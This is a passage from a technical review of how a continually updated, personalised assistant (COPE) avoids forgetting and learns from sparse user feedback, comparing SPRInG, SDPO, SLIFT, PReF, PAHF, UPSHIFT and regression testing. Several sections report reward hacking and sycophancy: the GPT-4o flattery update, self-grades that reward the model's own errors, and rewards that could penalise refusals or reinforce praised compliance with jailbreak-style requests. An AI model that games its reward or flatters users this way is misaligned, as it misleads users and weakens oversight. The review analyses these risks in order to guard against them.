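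Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers written by the current version of the model. Reinforcement learning makes some of these answers more likely and others less likely, so it builds on what the model already does. SFT can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have written.

They tested this explanation by changing where the SFT answers came from. SFT on correct answers written by the original model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. When the latest version of the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting, and the model learned the task about as well as before, or better.

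Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made almost no difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found little forgetting without a penalty when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and the use of software tools. The penalty may therefore give a developer who trains on-policy little extra protection against forgetting, especially at a weight as low as COPE's 0.01.

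### Can a developer predict forgetting?

Although the penalty itself seems to matter little, the KL divergence may still be a useful measurement. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the outputs of the original model, *π*₀, with those of the trained model, *π*, on prompts *x* from the new task:

E[KL(*π*₀(·|*x*) ‖ *π*(·|*x*))]

The larger this average was, the more the model had forgotten on unrelated tests. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models, and 96% in a small network that classified images. Applying this to COPE would mean comparing the old and new models' responses to ordinary user requests, which requires no ratings or old training data.

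In the image experiment, how far the weights had moved was a much poorer predictor, accounting for only 34% to 58% of the variation. COPE's low learning rate is therefore only indirect evidence that the model keeps its general abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to work out which correct labels would require the least change from the original outputs. Training on those labels with SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This supports their view that reinforcement learning forgets less because it tends to find a solution close to the original model.

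Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that the divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting. In that study, Qwen2.5-3B learned a science question-answering task faster with SFT, but SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits that supported its earlier abilities. A developer could use a rise in KL divergence as an early warning, but would still need to test the model's abilities directly.

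### How well this evidence applies to COPE

COPE's design fits these findings well. Its shared weights change only through reinforcement learning on text the current model writes, while supervised training on users' comments updates only the embeddings.

One of COPE's ablations let the comments change the shared weights as well, and the score fell from 4.69 to 4.18. Cao and colleagues suggest that this probably disrupted the model's general capabilities, which would agree with the research on SFT. But the score measures how well the model served the simulated users, and the paper gives no MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval results for this version, so the drop doesn't measure forgetting. Training on the comments could also have made the model write like a user giving feedback, or stored preferences in the shared weights that belonged in the embeddings. The result is still a good reason to keep comments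 out of the shared weights.

The rewards also differ. The experiments on forgetting rewarded answers that a program could check, whereas COPE often relies on a self-grade that may be wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 finds the policy closest to the original among those that always earn the reward. If the grader rewards only responses that agree with the user, even the closest such policy will agree with the user's mistakes.

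### Practising old abilities

Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing earlier kinds of data into the new training, a method called replay. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, even at a high learning rate. A low learning rate also reduces it but needs many more training steps.

A developer without the original data can have the model generate a substitute. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training that combined original data with answers from the unmodified model, Nemotron 3 Super. Generated examples let developers choose which abilities the model practises, such as chat or reasoning. COPE keeps a copy of the original model for its KL penalty, so it could use that copy to produce general answers and refusals for replay. These examples would also preserve the original model's mistakes, so the developer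 should check them first.

### Why refusals need their own test

Fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety behaviour. Chen and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues on this problem, and include two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, among their measures of forgetting.

The low average losses under reinforcement learning are encouraging, but an average over five tests can hide a serious failure on one of them. If accuracy fell by 5 points on one safety test and rose by 1 point on each of the other four, the average loss would be only 0.2 points.

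COPE's reward could discourage a deployed model from refusing dangerous requests. COPE's simulated users ask for help with everyday tasks, so the model rarely has a reason to refuse during training. If a real user asked for something dangerous, the completeness check might count a refusal as an unfinished task and give it a reward of 0. The user would probably rate the refusal low too, and the grader could learn to predict low ratings from similar users. A developer could avoid this by excluding such requests from training or by adding a separate rule that rewards appropriate refusals.

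### Updating only one user's adapter

Another approach freezes the base model, so that any damage is confined to one user. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) train a separate adapter for each user and try to update it only when that user's preferences have changed. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which expresses a change to a large table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million.

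SPRInG learns from text that users wrote themselves, so it doesn't depend on ratings. For each new piece of text, it calculates how probable the text is under the base model (*p*base) and under the model with the user's current adapter (*p*adapted). It then gives the text a score:

−log(*p*adapted/*p*base) + *α* log *p*base

The logarithms are averages per token, and Kim and Kim set *α* to 1. The expression before the plus sign is high when the adapter predicts the text poorly compared with the base model, which may mean the user's style has changed. The rest of the formula lowers the score of garbled text. An example with invented numbers shows how the two parts combine.

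| Ana's new text | Log *p*base | Log *p*adapted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review in her usual style | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| A review in a new style | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Garbled text | −5.0 | −5.5 | −4.5 |

The review in a new style gets the highest score. SPRInG trains the adapter on the top 30% of the new texts. It then recalculates the scores and stores up to 50 texts that still score highly. Kim and Kim call this store a replay buffer, but the adapter doesn't train on these texts again. Instead, SPRInG retrieves up to two of them when they closely match a new request. It then averages the model's predictions with and without the retrieved texts at each word.

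Kim and Kim tested SPRInG on scientific abstracts and product reviews written by real people, with 100 users for each task. They divided each user's history into five periods and used Gemma 3 4B as the base model. The scores below are for abstracts and measure word overlap between the generated abstract and the one the user wrote (ROUGE-1, from 0 to 1).

| Method | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
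|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.300 | 0.298 |
| Adapter repeatedly trained on the whole history | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.292 | 0.282 |
| CAMA, which replays selected old examples | 0.336 | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| SPRInG | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.351 |

Repeated training on a user's whole history eventually made the model worse than it was with no adapter, even at imitating that user. SPRInG avoided this decline. Its average scores were slightly but consistently higher than those of CAMA, the strongest competing method, with 0.350 versus 0.337 for abstracts and 0.326 versus 0.312 for reviews.

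About half of SPRInG's improvement on abstracts came from retrieval. The adapter alone raised the average score from 0.301 to 0.324, and adding the retrieved texts raised it to about 0.350. Larger adapters did worse in a test on 20 users, where SPRInG scored 0.350 with a rank-8 adapter, 0.332 with rank 16 and 0.336 with rank 32.

It is less clear that SPRInG detects real changes in preference. Training on the 30% of texts it selected gave an adapter score of 0.324 for abstracts, compared with 0.300 for training on everything. But training on a random 30% scored 0.312, so half of the benefit came from training on less. Kim and Kim also tried ranking texts only by their probability under the base model, which ignores the user's adapter, so it can't detect a change in that user. This scored 0.323 for abstracts and matched the full method on reviews.

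Kim and Kim also replaced a user's data with another person's for two periods and then switched back. The score in the final period was 0.346, compared with 0.349 without the interruption. The adapter had received new data from the original user before this test, so the result shows that it recovered quickly but not how much it had remembered.

All these scores measure resemblance to a user's writing, not whether an adapted model still solves maths problems or refuses harmful requests. However, the base model stays frozen, so if Ana's adapter damages her answers, the developer can remove it and return her to the original model without affecting Ben.

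### A regression test for continual updates

When everyone shares the trained weights, a developer needs to find damage before users do. A regression test is a fixed set of checks that each new version must pass before release. For an assistant like COPE, it should cover at least four areas:

- general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, including some long answers and conversations;
- harmful requests that the model should refuse, along with similar-looking harmless ones, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything;
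- true and false claims by users, to check that the model agrees only when it should;
- requests from users who have given no recent feedback, to detect interference from other people's ratings.

The developer should run the tests without an embedding and with a varied sample of users' embeddings. The test questions must stay out of the training data, including any replay data. Each area needs its own pass mark, since an improvement in maths can't compensate for refusing fewer harmful requests. Detecting rare failures requires a large sample, because even if the model correctly refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence.

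Developers need to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. If the only rule were that an update may lower the MMLU score by no more than half a point, 51 updates could lower it by 25 points without breaking the rule. A second rule could catch this slow decline by limiting the total loss since the original release to one point, while the first would still catch sudden damage.

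Frequent testing will also produce false alarms. If each test had an independent 5% chance of failing a sound model, the chance of at least one false alarm in 51 updates would be 93%. A developer could respond to a small drop by holding back the update and testing again with new questions. A large drop in refusals should stop the release immediately.

If the damage is real, the developer can restore a saved version. For COPE, each saved version should include the shared weights and all the user embeddings, because embeddings trained with one version of the weights may not suit another. At two bytes per number, the weights would take up about 3.4 gigabytes and each embedding about 40 kilobytes. After restoring a version, the developer could retrain it with the real ratings collected since it was saved, but should discard the damaged version's self-grades. If the decline was gradual, yesterday's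 version will be almost as bad as today's, so the developer also needs to keep much older versions, including the original.

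## What else can be learned from users who do not rate?

Ana rated only two of the assistant's 51 answers, but she may have replied to many of the others, for example to ask for a shorter version or correct a train time. A developer could learn from those replies, from the preferences of similar users, or from Ana's answer to a well-timed question. Unlike a self-grade, these sources all add information from people, so they help only when people provide it.

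### Learning from the next message

An assistant can often fix an answer when the user complains, but the fix doesn't carry over to later conversations. To make such fixes last, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) propose self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. SDPO trains a model to behave as it would have if it had already seen the user's next message.

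The software records the probability that the model gave to each token of its response. It then adds the user's next message to the original prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide, and calculates the probability of the same tokens again. The training signal for the token *y*ᵢ is

log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁) − log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

where *x* is the conversation up to the response and *o* is the user's next message. Training makes a token more probable if this difference is positive and less probable if it is negative.

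Suppose Ana asks how to get to Vienna, and the assistant answers "Fly to Vienna on Friday". She replies, "I'd rather take the train." With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability without her reply | Probability with her reply | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| to | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Vienna | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
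| Friday | 0.40 | 0.44 | +0.10 |

The update makes "Fly" less likely and leaves the probability of the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. A self-grade would be a single number for the whole answer, so training would need many more examples to identify the flight as the problem.

The method depends on the model treating the reply as a request. If the model treated it only as evidence of what the assistant had written, the signal for "Fly" would be positive, because people usually object to flying only after someone has suggested it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the signal for a whole response equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term, but the proof makes idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model uses those replies.

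Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. They also trained it on a random sample of WildChat of the same size.

| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
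| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and most of them depend on selecting conversations with useful feedback. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. Training it instead to copy the logged answers, which came from older GPT models, lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. SDPO's gains therefore can't have come from imitating those answers.

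To test personalisation, the researchers simulated a user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for a beginner. The trained Qwen3-4B beat the original model in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. It also adapted when the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions. However, the simulated user always replied, and Qwen3-8B both wrote those replies and judged the results.

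Real users often don't reply. Around 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations contained only one request and one response, so SDPO had no follow-up to learn from. When a user changes the subject, the signal is usually near zero but can be slightly positive. If Ana gives up on an itinerary and asks for a recipe instead, training might slightly reinforce the itinerary.

SDPO could also make an assistant more sycophantic. If Ana replies that antibiotics do help with colds, the signal will probably favour an answer that agrees with her. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest that principles for interpreting the user's message could be included alongside it in the prompt.

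### Deciding what a complaint should change

A complaint can contain valuable information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that comments helped models fix errors the models had missed. But Liu and colleagues found that training on such information can make a model worse. They had GPT-4o-mini replace answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or after being shown the complaint. They then trained two older models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on the replacements. The table shows their results with conversations from WildChat.

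| Replacement answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| Written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already specify what the user wants, and that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it follow explicit instructions less closely. When the complaints came from another source of conversations, training on them still lowered WildBench scores, and only Vicuna's score rose on MT-Bench.

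Finding the complaints is also difficult. GPT-4o-mini labelled every user message after the first in a set of conversations. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the actual feedback messages.

Even a real complaint may include several kinds of information. Suppose Ana replies to an itinerary, "The 9:14 doesn't run on Sundays. I'd prefer a paragraph. Also, how do I make lentil soup?" Listing a train that doesn't run would be a mistake for any user, the request for a paragraph is a matter of taste, and the question about soup has nothing to do with the itinerary.

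*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes SLIFT, a method that separates such a message into parts before training. A part is a Fix if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, a Spec if it describes one valid option among several, and a Null if it gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. Ana's message contains one of each.

SLIFT trains two adapters on a frozen model. The Generalist learns from the Fixes through a version of SDPO and writes a first answer. The Specialist learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the first answer, then decides whether to keep the answer or suggest a refinement. Nulls lead to no change.

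Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the user. The scores below are averages over the benchmark's test tasks.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.17 | 49.81 |
| SDPO | 49.56 | 48.69 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.88 | 51.42 |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 55.85 | 53.22 |

Keeping the two kinds of feedback apart seems to matter. Training the Generalist on both Fixes and Specs lowered Ministral's score from 53.22 to 51.05. The Specialist also needed examples of when to leave an answer alone. Without them, a version trained on real feedback scored 57.6% on IFEval instead of 69.7%, probably because it made unnecessary changes that broke the user's instructions.

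With real feedback, the gains were smaller on requests like those in the training data. SLIFT raised Ministral's win rate against the logged answers by only about one percentage point, although it improved IFEval by 3.8 points and AlpacaEval by 2.5. One reason may be feedback quality. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, diagnostic, specific and actionable. The feedback met all four criteria in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones, and matching the two sets by task type barely narrowed the gap. COPE's simulated comments may be similarly easy to learn from.

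SLIFT was also not designed to personalise. The Specialist receives the request and the answer but not who is asking, so it can't learn that Ana wants paragraphs and Ben wants lists. A developer could train a Specialist for each user, but each would have only that user's replies to learn from.

### Borrowing from other users

Another way to cope with scarce feedback is to assume that people's tastes vary along a few common dimensions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn these dimensions from many users and then estimate only how much each one matters to a new user. In their method, PReF, user *i*'s reward for a response is

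*r*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *λ*ᵢ₁*φ*₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *λ*ᵢ*J* *φJ*(*x*, *y*)

All users share the same base rewards *φ*, but each user has their own weights *λ*. Suppose *φ*₁ measures brevity and *φ*₂ measures formality, and Ana's weights are 1 and −0.5. If one answer scores 0.6 higher than another on brevity and 0.4 lower on formality, its reward is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 higher. The model predicts that Ana will prefer it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%.

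PReF learns a user's weights by showing pairs of answers and asking which is better. These choices are explicit feedback, but PReF needs them only once, when the user starts. A few are enough because there are only a handful of weights to estimate. PReF also chooses each pair to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible, and 15 comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

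The finished reward can guide a frozen model, for example by selecting the highest-reward answer from several the model writes. On simulated users, PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after 20.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers, and PReF learned their weights from the first 15. In the other 15, the volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This is more direct evidence than most personalisation studies offer, because the people whose preferences PReF had learned also judged the results. But the volunteers made all their choices in one sitting, so the trial can't show whether the weights would still suit them months later.

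The base rewards in this trial came from simulated users whose preferences differed on seven attributes, such as length. If none of the base rewards concerns transport, PReF can't represent Ana's dislike of flying, however many questions she answers. Learning better base rewards from real people requires many users to judge the same pairs of answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that few datasets include such judgements.

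*P-GenRM* can use the histories of similar users to help score answers. Its reward model reads a user's past choices, writes a description of the user and a set of criteria, and scores each answer against those criteria. It also sorts users into about 50 groups with similar preferences, and can then average scores based on the user's own history with scores based on the histories of similar users. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter version identified the answer a user had preferred.

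| Basis for the scores | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, the same for everyone | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Eight similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| User's own history, scored once | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| User's own history, scored eight times | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| Own history four times, plus four similar users | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| Own history 16 times, plus eight similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

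Using data from similar users in place of the user's own history works worse than using a reward model with no personal information. Adding such data to the user's history also helps little. Replacing four of the user's eight scores with scores from similar users changed the results by less than the standard error on both datasets.

*P-GenRM* also reports a test on users with little history, in which reward models ranked six language models by their answers. P-GenRM's rankings had an average correlation of 0.638 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.619 for Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters. Each correlation reported for a single topic is a value that one ranking of six items can produce, so each may come from a single ranking of the six models. If so, 0.019 is the smallest difference the test could have shown. The reference ranking also came from language models,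 so the result is weak evidence about what new users want.

### Asking before acting

The assistant could also ask Ana whether she wants to fly. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea in a system called PAHF. When a request is ambiguous, the agent first searches a store of short written notes about the user. If it finds nothing relevant, it asks a question, saves the answer as a note and then acts. If the user corrects the action, PAHF adds a note or rewrites an old one.

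Questions and corrections fix different mistakes. A question helps when the agent can detect that information is missing. If a note says that Ana prefers trains but she has since changed her mind, nothing prompts the agent to ask, and only a correction will reveal the problem.

Liang and colleagues give a bound on the number of mistakes. Over *T* requests, of which a share *γ* are ambiguous, and with *K* changes in the user's preferences, the expected number is at most proportional to

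*K* + *γT*/*m*ᵏ

where *k* is the number of questions per ambiguous request and *m* is the number of equally informative answers to each. For 100 requests, of which 30 are ambiguous, one question with four possible answers gives 30/4 = 7.5 for the second term, and two questions give about 1.9.

The bound assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after every change. If Ana corrected each mistake with a probability of 1%, the agent would make 100 mistakes on average before she corrected an outdated note. PAHF therefore still depends on user feedback, but people may be more willing to give corrections than ratings because a correction also helps them get the task done.

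The researchers tested PAHF with simulated users on household tasks, such as fetching a favourite drink, and on online shopping. They measured success on new tasks after the agent had learned a user's preferences, and again after those preferences had changed and the agent had received more feedback. The agent received no feedback during either test.

| Method | Household, initial | Household, after change | Shopping, initial | Shopping, after change |
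|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Corrections account for most of the success. After the change, an agent that could only ask questions did worse on household tasks than one with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and stopped asking. Adding questions to corrections improved the final scores by at most 3.4 percentage points, but it prevented many mistakes while the agent was still learning.

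Liang and colleagues recorded how often the agent needed feedback, but simulated users can't show how annoying its questions would be. A simple rule is to ask only when the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do is greater than the burden of the question. Suppose a question takes Ana 20 seconds to answer, and the assistant has a 40% chance of guessing wrong. If planning a trip around the wrong form of transport would waste ten minutes of her time, the expected loss is four minutes, so the assistant should ask. If using the wrong format would waste ten seconds, the expected loss is four seconds, so it should guess. A question is worth a little more than this rule suggests if the answer will also be useful later.

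Ana can read, correct or delete PAHF's notes, which she can't do with an embedding. COPE gets better results with retrieval, which suggests that notes and self-grades can work together. But personal memories can increase sycophancy, so a readable note isn't necessarily safer to use, even though it is easier to correct.

### Steering a frozen model

If Ana often asks for shorter answers, the software can also summarise those requests as a change in the model's internal activity. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, do this without any training. For each past conversation, the software compares the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at a given layer, during its first answer and during a later answer that followed the user's feedback. It averages the differences over *S* conversations:

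*v* = (1/*S*) Σ (*h*ₛ,later − *h*ₛ,first)

When the user makes a new request, the software adds *αv* to the hidden state as the model writes. The number *α* sets the strength of the effect, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

Averaging should cancel out changes specific to one conversation, such as a corrected train time, and keep those that recur. But it can also cancel real preferences. If Ana wants shorter recipes and longer itineraries, the two changes roughly oppose each other, and their average may not affect length.

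Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT on new topics with 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. They ranked the original and steered models with Elo ratings, which place models on a single scale based on many pairwise comparisons. The best version of UPSHIFT raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1364 to 1605, and Qwen3-32B's from 1342 to 1592. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead this large would win about 80% of comparisons.

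The study also tested other users' directions and the reverse of the user's own direction. According to Wang and colleagues, these controls show that the gain came from the user's own preferences. However, a language model that had read the user's profile judged every comparison, and the profiles contained biographical facts but no stated preferences about answers. The judge and the simulated user may therefore have relied on the same stereotypes, such as what an accountant likes to read.

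UPSHIFT needs several conversations in which the user asked for changes, so it can't help a new user or one who never comments. Like SPRInG's adapters, a steering vector affects only one user and is easy to remove. Ana could turn hers off, but she couldn't read it to see what it had captured, any more than she could read an embedding.

### Training products on user behaviour

Companies have already trained widely used assistants on user reactions, and this can go wrong. The clearest example from a developer is OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users. Part of its reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so contact with real people doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking.

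The hearts on Meta's chatbot have a different weakness. People often use them to end a conversation warmly, so a model trained too hard on predicted hearts could get more of them by saying goodbye affectionately, without giving better answers.

Using praise in conversations as a reward can also be unsafe. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with inappropriate requests, including attempts to get around its safety training. In both datasets they studied, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones. A developer who rewarded every answer that users thanked the model for would therefore reward some answers to requests it should have refused.

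### Comparing the signals

The table compares self-grades with these alternatives. Coverage is the share of responses for which a method can give a signal or a personalised score.

| Signal | Coverage | Contact with the real user | How to reverse its effect | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grades (COPE) | Every response | Only through past ratings | Restore earlier weights and embeddings | The model rewards its own mistakes |
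| Next messages (SDPO) | Responses that get a reply | Direct, in the user's own words | Restore earlier weights | The model learns whatever the user pushes for |
| Sorted feedback (SLIFT) | Responses that get a usable reply | Direct, but a model interprets it | Remove the adapters | One person's taste can affect everyone |
| Shared base rewards (PReF) | Every response, after 10 to 15 comparisons | Direct, but only at the start | Reset the user's weights | Some tastes don't fit the base rewards |
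| Similar users (*P-GenRM*) | Every response, if the user has some history | Mostly through other people | Leave out the other users' scores | The user differs from the group |
| Questions and notes (PAHF) | Tasks where the agent asks or the user corrects it | Direct | Edit or delete the notes | Questions interrupt, and uncorrected notes go out of date |
| Steering vector (UPSHIFT) | Every response, after several revised conversations | Only through past revisions | Set the strength to zero | Averaging hides preferences that depend on the task |
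| Thumbs and hearts from all users | Usually under 1% of responses | Direct, but pooled across users | Restore earlier weights | The model learns to win reactions |
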